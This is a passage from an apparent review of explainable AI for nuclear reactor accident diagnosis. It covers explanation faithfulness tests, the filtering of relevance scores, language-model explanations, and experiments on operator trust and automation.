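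*Post-hoc Interpretability Based Parameter Selection* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2022) reports a very different ranking for another LOCA model. Their network finds the position and size of a break in the HPR1000 from 38 readings, which they ranked by combining two explanation methods. The level in the safety injection tanks came first, followed by the speed of the coolant pump in the broken loop and the coolant pressure. The two papers' rankings don't contradict each other, because they describe models with different inputs and tasks, not the accident itself. Najar and Wang's network doesn't use either of the top two readings in Li, Li and Qiu's ranking.

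Li, Li and Qiu retrained the network on only the 15 top-ranked readings, and its accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the original. Those 15 readings are therefore sufficient, but 15 others might have worked as well. An average ranking can also mislead in a particular accident. In smaller breaks, the injection tanks do not open within the 100 seconds of data that the network receives, so the top-ranked reading contributes nothing.

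In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents* (2026), Najar and Wang classify accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances. They compare several models and prefer a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, because it is accurate and fast. They also explain the model's mistakes and check the explanations against engineering principles. Explaining mistakes is more useful than explaining successes, since the crew most needs help when the model is wrong. But this check only shows whether an explanation makes sense in engineering terms, and an explanation that doesn't can still accurately describe why the model went wrong.

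### Removing readings to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it makes sense to an operator, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two. It also argues that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

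Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights don't show how the classifier chose its answers.

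The deletion test checks faithfulness without human judgement. It removes readings one at a time, from the highest relevance score down, and measures how far the model's performance falls. In the two-sensor example, removing radiation first lowers the tube rupture score from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing pressure first lowers it only to 0.6. This agrees with the Shapley values. Researchers usually summarise the test by the area under the curve of performance against the number of readings removed. A smaller area means the explanation ranked the important readings higher.

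In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) used this test on a network that diagnoses abnormal events. They simulated a pressurised water reactor with two coolant loops and recorded 391 readings from 30 systems every second for a minute. The data cover normal operation and 15 abnormal events, including a leaking steam generator tube, a loss of condenser vacuum and several valve failures.

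The plant readings form an image of 38 by 50 pixels, with readings from the same system placed together and some repeated to fill the space. One layer of the image holds the current values and the other holds the changes over five seconds. A convolutional network detects local patterns in the image, which suits abnormal events because they often disturb only a small part of the plant. The network was right in 99.98 per cent of cases on 315 new scenarios.

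Shin and colleagues explained diagnoses with the positive-only form of layer-wise relevance propagation, so that conflicting evidence would not confuse operators. In the deletion test, they replaced up to ten readings with their normal values. They compared three networks and also tried two other explanation methods, saliency mapping and Grad-CAM, on the main one. Saliency mapping scores each input by how strongly a small change in it affects the output. Grad-CAM uses similar sensitivities to find the important regions in a convolutional layer.

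| Arrangement of the readings | Explanation method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Image, grouped by system | Relevance propagation | 9.38 |
| Single row, grouped by system | Relevance propagation | 9.43 |
| Single row, random order | Relevance propagation | 9.69 |
| Image, grouped by system | Grad-CAM | 9.60 |
| Image, grouped by system | Saliency mapping | 9.96 |

An area of 10 would mean that removing the readings made no difference. Relevance propagation did better than the other two methods on the same network, which is fair evidence that it is the most faithful of the three. But all the differences are small. An area of 9.38 means that performance averaged about 94 per cent of the maximum, so the network usually got the right answer even without the readings that the explanation ranked highest. Many of the other readings probably contained enough information for the diagnosis.

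Shin and colleagues also conclude that grouping the readings by system makes the explanations more faithful. The test can't establish this, because it compares different networks. Even if both explanations are perfectly faithful, a network that relies on a few readings loses accuracy faster when those readings are removed than one that relies on many. The network that relies on many may be better for safety, since a single broken sensor would do it less harm.

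Like SHAP, the deletion test puts one normal reading among abnormal ones, which creates a state the plant may never be in. Performance may then fall because the data are unusual. Removing ten readings at random would show how much of the fall is due to the unusual data.

### A filter that can hide a warning

Shin and colleagues do not show these relevance scores to operators as they are. They first pass them through a multilevel flow model, a diagram of how mass and energy move between the plant's systems. The filter works as follows:

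1. The program enters the diagnosed event in the diagram, for example as abnormally high flow through a steam generator tube.
2. It follows the physical consequences from system to system, which produces a tree with several branches.
3. It gives each system the highest relevance score among its readings and adds up the scores along each branch.
4. It displays the systems on the branch with the highest total and leaves out all the others.

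The operator sees the diagnosis and a map of the plant with the selected systems marked in red. The network's confidence and the relevance scores do not appear on the main screen. Shin and colleagues illustrate the result with three events:

| Event | Systems in the usual entry conditions | Most relevant systems for the network | Systems shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Pressuriser, reactor coolant, volume control tank, charging | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressuriser |
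| Loss of seal water to a coolant pump | Coolant pump | Reactor, coolant pump, moisture and reheat steam | Reactor, coolant pump, volume control tank |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate, low-pressure turbine exhaust | Condensate, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

Essential service water carries heat away from safety equipment and has no obvious connection with a tube leak. The filter removes it from the explanations of both the tube leak and the loss of condenser vacuum. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter to the model's diagnosis in the condenser case, but say that showing it could interfere with operators' reasoning.

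Filtering out the odd relevance scores makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. A classifier learns whatever separates its classes, which need not be the cause of the event, so the service water readings may help the network rule out other events on its list. But the readings might also differ between the simulated events for some accidental reason, such as how the researchers set up the runs. The network would then have learned a shortcut that could fail in a real plant with a different service water pump running, and the filter would remove the relevance scores that could warn of this.

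Developers could check this by setting the six service water readings to other normal values and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Shin and colleagues ran the deletion test on the relevance scores before filtering, so it does not measure how faithful the displayed explanation is.

Another problem is that the filter starts from the diagnosis. If the network wrongly reports a tube leak, the program still builds the tree of consequences for a tube leak and picks its best branch. The operator would see a physically consistent explanation of something that isn't happening. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it for a serious decision, such as a judge using a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend.

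Filtering may still be worthwhile, because operators have little attention to spare during an event and a map covered with marginal systems would be of no use to them. One compromise is to filter the display but report how much was left out. Suppose the service water scores 0.9, the steam generator 0.3, the feedwater heater 0.2 and the pressuriser 0.1. If the filter removed the service water, it would keep 0.6 of a total of 1.5, or 40 per cent. The system could warn the crew whenever this share was unusually low, and engineers could study the unfiltered scores before the system entered service.

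### A second classifier to judge the first

Shin and Lee, two of the same researchers, had already used unusual relevance scores to warn of a possible misdiagnosis in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI* (2024). They assumed that correct diagnoses of an event produce similar relevance patterns and that wrong ones do not. They trained a second classifier to recognise the normal pattern for each of the 15 events. To give it examples of wrong patterns, they also calculated the relevance scores for the event that the network ranked second, as if that had been the diagnosis.

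They tested the system on readings with five times as much noise as the noisiest training data. The first network's accuracy fell to 85.8 per cent, which left 5,755 wrong diagnoses. The second classifier flagged 88 per cent of these as untrustworthy, along with 3 per cent of the correct ones. About 2 per cent of the diagnoses it did not flag were wrong, compared with 14 per cent of all diagnoses. A journal version, *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025), reports that about 80 per cent of misdiagnoses were caught.

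These results depend on the first network being wrong often. If it were wrong once in 100 diagnoses, only about 22 per cent of the warnings would be justified.

Noise caused the mistakes in this test and probably disturbed the relevance scores too. The second-ranked event is a good proxy for confusion between two known events, but not for an event missing from the list, which Shin and Lee did not test. They also did not check whether a simple threshold on the confidence score would have caught the same mistakes, in which case the second classifier would add little.

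If a designer combines the two ideas, the second classifier has to receive the relevance scores before the flow model filters them, because the flow model removes the irregularities that the classifier is meant to detect.

*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) uses a model to detect unusual reactor data, then uses SHAP to divide the model's error among the signals and find falsified ones. In the tests, falsified signals had negative contributions, while genuine signals had contributions close to zero. It also uses a separate set of rules to look for the sensors at fault. An unusual pattern doesn't prove tampering, so someone still has to investigate it.

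### Diagnosis by rules

All these methods try to reconstruct afterwards what a network did. A rule-based system avoids the problem because the steps that lead to its diagnosis are also the explanation. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe a system of this kind called PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It contains equations that the readings must satisfy in a healthy plant. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot side loses must equal the heat that the cold side gains:

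residual = heat lost by the hot side − heat gained by the cold side

If the residual differs from zero by more than noise would cause, one of the sensors or components in the equation has a fault. Each possible fault moves a particular combination of residuals away from zero. In a test on a loop of liquid sodium, staff added 10°C to the reading of one thermocouple. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. Only one of the possible faults produces that combination, so PRO-AID identified the thermocouple.

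An engineer can check every step of this reasoning. A combination that matches no known fault would also stand out, whereas a softmax network always outputs one of the faults on its list. The drawback is that engineers must write equations for every component and fit them to plant data. Diagnosing one false thermocouple reading is also much simpler than diagnosing a LOCA, which would violate many of the equations at once.

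### Explanations written by language models

A list of residuals or relevance scores is hard to read in a hurry, but a language model can turn it into sentences. Dave and colleagues connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID so that operators could ask questions, such as why the system had ruled out the other faults. GPT-4 correctly answered that each of those faults would have violated a different set of equations.

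Its comments on individual sensors were less reliable. For a healthy thermocouple, it wrote that the average was rising and the readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but the reasons did not support it, and an operator who read only the conclusion would have missed this.

The most thorough test of such explanations is Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. It does not involve a nuclear plant but simulated faults in a tank and a heated vessel. Fixed statistical tests decide whether an unusual reading comes from a change in the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or leave the cause undetermined. The language model receives the decision with the evidence and only writes the explanation. A program then checks the text against six rules:

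- It has the required format.
- It names the cause that the tests decided on.
- Every number in it appears in the evidence.
- The check it recommends belongs to that cause.
- It does not assert a different cause.
- It has no more than 80 words.

If the text breaks a rule or the language model fails to answer, the operator gets a standard text instead. With four language models, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed, and the other four explanations had only a formatting error. When Klymenko simulated failures of the model server, the standard text appeared within 10.3 seconds.

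An explanation can pass the rules and still be unfaithful to the evidence. Klymenko read 50 of the accepted texts and judged 46 faithful. Three of the others described growing noise as a constant error in the instrument, and one described a sudden jump as a constant error or slow drift. Two texts gave 40 seconds as how long a reading had been stuck, but that was how long the tests had taken to reach a decision. This error passed the number rule because 40 seconds appeared in the evidence. Klymenko was the only rater and also designed the system.

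A good explanation can still contain little specific information. The smallest model took about a quarter of a second, but only 14 per cent of its texts included a measurement from the evidence. Most only restated what the cause means. The largest model included a measurement in 65 per cent of its texts but took about 15 seconds, which is slow for a display in the first minutes of an accident.

The tests gave the wrong diagnosis in 26 of the 260 incidents, and the language models explained these diagnoses just as readily as the correct ones, because the rules reject any text that names a different cause from the one the tests gave. An operator therefore can't use the quality of the writing to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

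Replacing the statistical tests with a neural network would add another source of error. The evidence would then be relevance scores, which may misrepresent the network, so a text could describe the scores accurately and still give the wrong reason for the diagnosis.

Other recent systems restrict the information their language models can use. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model entries from a database of faults, equipment and required actions. A review of the resulting texts found no invented equipment or failures. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which includes a nuclear example, passes some questions to separate diagnostic tools and answers others from a similar database.

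### When the language model makes the diagnosis

Some researchers let the language model do the diagnosis as well. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) converts sensor signals into written summaries of trends, cycles and deviations. The language model then works through a tree of questions, consults old maintenance records and requests further signals. Li and Zhao tested the method on an industrial process in which several fluids flow together. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model access to documents and a prediction program in a reactor simulator, where it dealt with an abnormal boron concentration.

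Klymenko's results are evidence against this division of labour, at least for small models. The four models found the right cause in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents when given the same evidence as the statistical tests but not the tests' decision. The tests found it in 90 per cent. With only the raw readings, the models were right in 5 to 41 per cent, and two of them attributed nearly every incident to the instrument. All four run on a single graphics card and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do much better.

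A better diagnosis would not necessarily make the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a text generator trained on human explanations learns to sound convincing, but its text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *G-SHARE* (2026), which analyses written reports of human errors at nuclear plants, makes the language model follow a formal diagnostic guideline because free-form answers can contradict themselves. Following the guideline makes the reasoning easier to check, but the model could still write steps that played no part in its conclusion.

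Researchers can test for that by changing a reading that the text calls decisive and seeing whether the diagnosis changes too. They can also intervene inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes how switching off certain neurons in a language model adapted to reactor safety made its technical answers less detailed and accurate. This is a deletion test on the model's neurons instead of its inputs. It shows that the answers depended on those neurons, but not that any sentence in the answers gives the real reason for a diagnosis.

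## What tests of diagnostic aids with operators have found

Only experiments with people can show whether a crew diagnoses accidents better with a model than without it, because the model's accuracy on simulated accidents doesn't measure this. Researchers have run few such experiments. Most tested aids that were older or simpler than the neural networks described so far, and several used students instead of operators.

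### Early trials of expert systems

In spring 1991, researchers at Halden in Norway tested DISKET, a rule-based expert system for diagnosing faults from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. Operators diagnosed disturbances in a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor, with or without DISKET. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators with DISKET made better diagnoses. Their searches were also more direct, much narrower and more focused than those of operators without it.

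The narrow search may be part of the benefit, since nobody can check hundreds of readings in a few minutes. But if an aid points operators to the wrong part of the plant, a narrow search makes them less likely to notice the reading that would reveal the mistake, even if the aid improves diagnoses on average.

In *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994) built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and compared its users with a control group in a model of an ordinary control room. They thought nobody could predict whether an aid would help, because operators might have too little to do if they only followed its advice, or too much if they had to understand and check another system. The aided group did better on malfunctions with several causes and on malfunctions that the participants had not practised in training.

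Crews most need help with multiple faults and faults they haven't trained for, but Sassen and colleagues' result may not carry over to a neural network. They used a knowledge-based system, which infers the causes and consequences of a fault, whereas a classifier handles multiple and untrained faults poorly. It may even have the same gaps in its training as the crew, because both learn mainly from textbook accidents in a simulator.

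Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested an aid that works more like a classifier, identifying the right abnormal operating procedure. The participants were 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new operators. According to the summary in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the aid reduced errors and decision time by 25 per cent each, raised decision accuracy by 18 per cent and lowered mental workload. Experienced operators might gain less because they already know many of the procedures' entry conditions.

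### Two licensed crews in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory in the United States worked with licensed operators. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes its prototype, COSS, which supports operators of the chemical and volume control system. The chemical and volume control system adds water to the reactor coolant and removes water from it, so a leak often shows up there early. The simulator had full-size touchscreen control panels, so the researchers could compare the plant's existing analogue controls with a version that combined analogue and digital displays.

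The evaluation, with two three-person crews from a large US utility, found problems of style, insights into how the crews operate the plant and points to consider in later designs. Tests like this are good for finding a misleading label or a misplaced display, but two crews are too few to show that an aid improves diagnosis. If one crew found a leak in four minutes with the aid and the other took six without it, the first crew might have been faster anyway.

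### An AI system in a simulated chemical plant

The Politecnico di Torino in Italy ran a much larger experiment, though not with a nuclear plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They divided them equally into four groups:

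- Paper procedures, with all alarms displayed alike
- Paper procedures, with alarms coloured by priority
- On-screen procedures, with alarms coloured by priority
- An AI system in addition to the on-screen procedures and coloured alarms

The AI system combined two models. One was an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that experts build to link causes, readings and possible actions. The other had learned by trial and error which control settings bring the plant back to normal. Together they detected a deviation and gave the participant instructions for correcting it, including which value to set.

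Abbas and colleagues compared students with and without the AI in the same simulated plant. They report 47 participants, but their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The students with the AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, set off fewer alarms and kept closer to the correct control actions. They also rated their workload lower. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor vessel, were nearly the same in both groups. The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, so their averages don't show how many seconds the AI saved.

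The paper gives inconsistent results for situation awareness, which means knowing the plant's state, what it means and what will happen next. The abstract reports that awareness increased, but the results section reports lower scores with the AI on both measures. One measure, SART, is a questionnaire normally scored as understanding of the situation plus spare attention minus the demands on attention. The paper's formula is demands minus spare attention, so a low score would mean that the students had attention to spare, not that they were less aware. The other measure, SPAM, uses questions asked during the task, such as which alarm to check first. That score was also lower, so the AI may well have reduced awareness, but the evidence is weaker than if both measures had clearly shown a drop.

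The benefit shrank when the students were busiest. In the hardest scenario, with a flood of alarms, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The students followed the suggested values less closely, took longer to act and opened more procedures to verify the advice. A harder scenario would have slowed anyone down, but an aid for nuclear accidents has to work under these conditions.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed participants and report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Several did not notice its suggestion at first.

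Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until the operator asks for them, so that people use their own judgement first. They did not test this. One drawback is that a crew as sure of a wrong explanation as the one at Three Mile Island would have no reason to ask.

The participants also had only an hour of training. Licensed operators know their procedures far better, so they could depend less on an aid or notice sooner when it is wrong.

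### Faster emergency procedures, with the diagnosis assumed

The most impressive time saving in a nuclear simulator comes from a test of an aid that did not diagnose the accident. Kang and Lee describe the aid, EGIS, in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*. EGIS is a computer system that replaces paper emergency procedures. It displays only the tasks the plant's current state requires, scores each critical safety function from 0 to 100, and uses a multilevel flow model to show how a fault affects other systems. It assumes a separate AI module has already identified the accident.

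In the pilot test, seven graduate students in nuclear engineering each dealt with a LOCA from a 20 cm² pipe break in the Compact Nuclear Simulator, once with paper procedures and once with EGIS.

| | Paper procedures | EGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 24 min 8 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Tasks observed per student | 36 | 6 |
| Errors in those tasks, all students | 8 | 0 |
| Errors in the 6 tasks observed in both | 2 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
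| Errors in the 3 diagnostic tasks | 1 of 21 | Not tested |

The difference in time is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But the students had to diagnose the accident themselves only when they used paper, which must account for some of the difference. They also faced the same accident twice, and Kang and Lee do not say which version came first. Anyone who used paper first would have known which accident to expect the second time.

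The comparison of eight errors with none is much less convincing, because on paper the students had six times as many chances to make an error. On the six tasks observed in both versions, they made two errors on paper and none with EGIS. If EGIS made no difference and the true error rate was 2 in 42, about one in eight such tests would still show no errors with EGIS. Also, one student made five of the eight errors.

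Kang and Lee left measuring workload and situation awareness to later experiments. They assume the AI's diagnosis is reliable, citing the high accuracy of published models, including Choi and Lee's and Yang and Kim's. Those models can still be wrong, so a proper test of EGIS would include runs in which the AI module misidentifies the accident.

### The work of checking the aid

The Torino experiments give some support to the worry that an aid adds one more thing for operators to check. Participants tended to agree when Abbas and colleagues asked whether the AI's suggestions added to their work. Yet the same people reacted faster, and the AI group as a whole reported a lower workload than the group without it. These findings are compatible if the aid saves more work than it creates.

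A simple model shows when it saves time. Let t be the time a crew needs to diagnose an accident alone, c the time it needs to check the aid's diagnosis, and a the share of diagnoses that are right. If the crew always recognises a wrong diagnosis and then starts from scratch:

average time with the aid = c + (1 − a) × t

Checking the aid's diagnosis first saves time on average if the check takes less time than the crew's unaided diagnosis multiplied by the fraction of cases the aid gets right. Suppose that a crew needs ten minutes to diagnose an accident alone and three minutes to check the aid's answer, and that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time. The average time falls from ten minutes to four, but when the aid is wrong the crew needs 13 minutes, because it must make its own diagnosis after the check.

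The aid can reduce work on average and still add to it in the worst accidents, because it is most likely to be wrong about unusual events. An average workload score from a test in which the aid is always right would not show this. The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that the check catches every error. A crew can save the three minutes by not checking, and has more reason to do so after the aid has been right many times in a row.

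The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* describes a related problem with highly automated plants. Automation can reduce routine workload, but operators may then have little to do for long periods and face a sudden rise in demand when something goes wrong. This matters more for a system like EGIS, which also decides which tasks the crew sees, than for an aid that only diagnoses accidents, because with such an aid the crew still operates the plant.

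### Does more automation make failures worse?

Human factors researchers have argued for years about the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The idea is that more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but operators lose track of what is happening and do worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which combined 18 experiments and found this trade-off. They concede that it included few studies of real operators doing complex work.

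The degree of automation depends on how much thinking and acting the machine takes over. A display that highlights unusual readings has a low degree, one that interprets them has a higher degree, and one that chooses or carries out the response has a higher degree still. The meta-analysis found that harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An aid that names the accident stops just short of selecting actions. In a control room, though, the difference is small, because a diagnosis of "steam generator tube rupture" amounts to an instruction to open procedure E-3.

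Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures for testing a pressure relief system, by hand and with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the effect predicts. Workload did not change significantly, and neither did the crews' performance when a valve failed to close. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

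Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working, so the experiment did not test a failure of the automation.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant variables were important, not what state they were in.
- The operators themselves reported more difficulty with higher automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
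- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). According to their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), the rise in awareness only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), while the fall in operators' ratings of how well they cooperated with the automation was clearer (p = 0.01). An earlier experiment on a simulator of the French utility EDF found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, its participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated system.

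Jamieson and Skraaning's best argument may come from their attempt to rank six realistic simulator scenarios by level of automation, using how often and for how long automatic devices acted. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. A rule about the effects of more automation is hard to apply if nobody can say which of two real situations is more automated. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether levels-of-automation frameworks help designers at all.

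The first of the five objections matters most for diagnostic aids. The eight crews coped with a plant fault while their aid worked properly, which is reassuring but doesn't show how they would have coped with a wrong diagnosis. The meta-analysis doesn't help much either, because its results for failures come from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to take over by hand. A classifier that misidentifies an accident keeps running, and the crew gets no signal to take over.

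More recent work has not closed this gap. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator control task in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. A high degree of automation and one in which the operator consents to the system's actions did best overall. Both sides of the dispute would expect high automation to do well as long as it works.

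### Machine learning and licensed operators

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given licensed operators a machine-learning diagnosis of a nuclear accident and measured whether they diagnosed it better than without one. The existing experiments each cover part of the question:

| Aid | Participants | What the aid did | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISKET | Operators | Diagnosed faults by rules | Better diagnoses |
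| Sassen and colleagues' system | Aided group and control group | Inferred causes and consequences | Better on multiple and unpractised faults |
| Hsieh and colleagues' system | 32 students | Identified the abnormal procedure | Fewer errors, faster decisions |
| COSS | 2 licensed crews | Supported one plant system | Design lessons only |
| Torino AI system | 47 students | Recommended actions in a chemical plant | Faster and more accurate, similar consequences |
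| EGIS | 7 students | Selected tasks after an assumed diagnosis | Faster, too few errors to compare |
| Automated procedures at Halden | 8 licensed crews | Carried out procedure steps | No significant effect after a valve failure |

A correct diagnosis probably helps. DISKET's users, Sassen and colleagues' participants and Hsieh and colleagues' students all did better with an aid, although the aids and the groups tested differed. Almost no studies have measured the harm from an incorrect diagnosis.

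One reason for the gap is that a convincing trial would need many crews. If crews misdiagnosed 20 per cent of difficult accidents and an aid halved this, researchers would need about 200 runs with the aid and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance. Eight crews working through four accidents each would provide 32 runs. Small trials can still detect large differences in time, as Kang and Lee's did, which may be why time savings are better documented than reductions in error.

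Testing how crews respond to wrong diagnoses is harder still. If a model is wrong in 3 per cent of accidents, 100 runs will contain about three errors, too few to study. Researchers can insert wrong diagnoses, but crews that see an error in every third run will soon start to check everything, which they might not do in a plant where the model had been right for years. The most realistic test would give each crew a long series of correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one, but this would take a lot of simulator time and yield only one useful result per crew.

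## Whether explanations lead operators to trust the right diagnoses

Many developers add explanations to an accident classifier in the hope that operators will trust it and use it well. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Operators ignore advice that they don't understand.
2. Explanations give them that understanding.
3. Operators who understand a model trust it more.
4. Operators who trust a model use it correctly.

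The fourth step is the weakest, because an operator can trust a wrong diagnosis as easily as a right one. Experiments have also raised problems with the other three steps. Most of these experiments were done in medicine, transport and the laboratory, since very few have tested explanations on licensed nuclear operators.

### Where trust comes from

Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, review research on trust in automation for Idaho National Laboratory. They describe two theories. The first, by Lee and See, gives trust three possible bases:

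- Performance: how the system has behaved so far, including how often it is right, what errors it makes and how fast it responds.
- Process: how its algorithm works.
- Purpose: why its developers built it.

The second theory, by Hoff and Bashir, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how difficult the task is and how busy or self-confident the operator feels. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. It starts with the system's reputation and changes as the operator sees how well it works.

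Explanations of a diagnosis mainly describe how the AI reached it, so they affect only part of an operator's trust. A good track record can build trust without explanations. Few operators know how the electronics inside a pressure gauge work, but they trust the gauge because it has been right for years. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which an AI system's performance and reliability predicted how much people trusted it.

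A good track record can also lead people to trust an AI too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the gap.

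A short track record is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that is wrong 6 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 50 diagnoses right in a row. To rule out an error rate of 2 per cent with the same confidence, a crew would have to see about 150 correct diagnoses in a row. No crew could run that many simulated accidents just to test a diagnostic aid. Developers can run thousands and give the crew the results, but those simulations cover only the kinds of accident the developers thought to include.

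### People follow advice that nobody explains

Operators do not always ignore advice they don't understand. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, their first choice was right for 11.5 per cent of the images. Accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points among doctors who saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and by about 18 points among those who also read a written explanation. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the first group clearly used the advice without an explanation.

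In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 20 radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres. The radiologists looked for lung nodules on seven scans each, then saw an AI system's findings and could change their assessment. Half of them also saw each nodule's characteristics as an explanation, but they changed their assessments about as often as the other half.

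The best evidence for the claim concerns people's willingness to adopt a system. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested an aid that proposes new routes for aircraft on a collision course. Their participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors with long experience as controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. One version of the aid showed only its proposed routes, while the other also showed a heat map of the alternatives its algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

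The participants were more willing to use the version with the heat map, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Their brain activity also indicated a slightly lower workload. But they didn't think the heat map improved their work, and in interviews the experts preferred the version without it. The experts worried that it would clutter the screen, hide important information and narrow their attention. They also asked for more explainability before they would trust such a system, so they may want explanations in training but not while directing traffic. The study did not measure whether the controllers made better decisions.

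An operator can also understand advice and still ignore it. In the Torino experiments with a simulated chemical plant, some participants gave up on the AI because they thought its instructions conflicted with the written procedure. An explanation might have resolved the conflict or confirmed it.

### What operators learn from seeing inside the automation

Explanations based on relevance scores, such as those from SHAP, describe the model, but operators mainly want to understand the plant. Human factors researchers use the broader term "transparency" for making an automated system's goals, reasoning and activities visible to its users.

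The most relevant experiments are in Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, because they used licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two concerned local automation, such as the controllers, interlocks and protection functions that operate individual pumps and valves. The displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved, and in the second experiment the operators also heard spoken messages. In the third, an automated system carried out the procedures for starting up the plant from cold while the crew supervised it. Two extra displays showed its current step, what it had done and what it would do next.

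The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* gives the results in more detail:

| Experiment | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local automation | No difference | Lower | Better: faster responses, more deviations detected |
| 2. Local automation with spoken messages | Higher when the messages gave the cause of a fault | Lower | Better, as in the first experiment |
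| 3. Automated procedures | No difference | No difference | No benefit, and fewer deviations detected |

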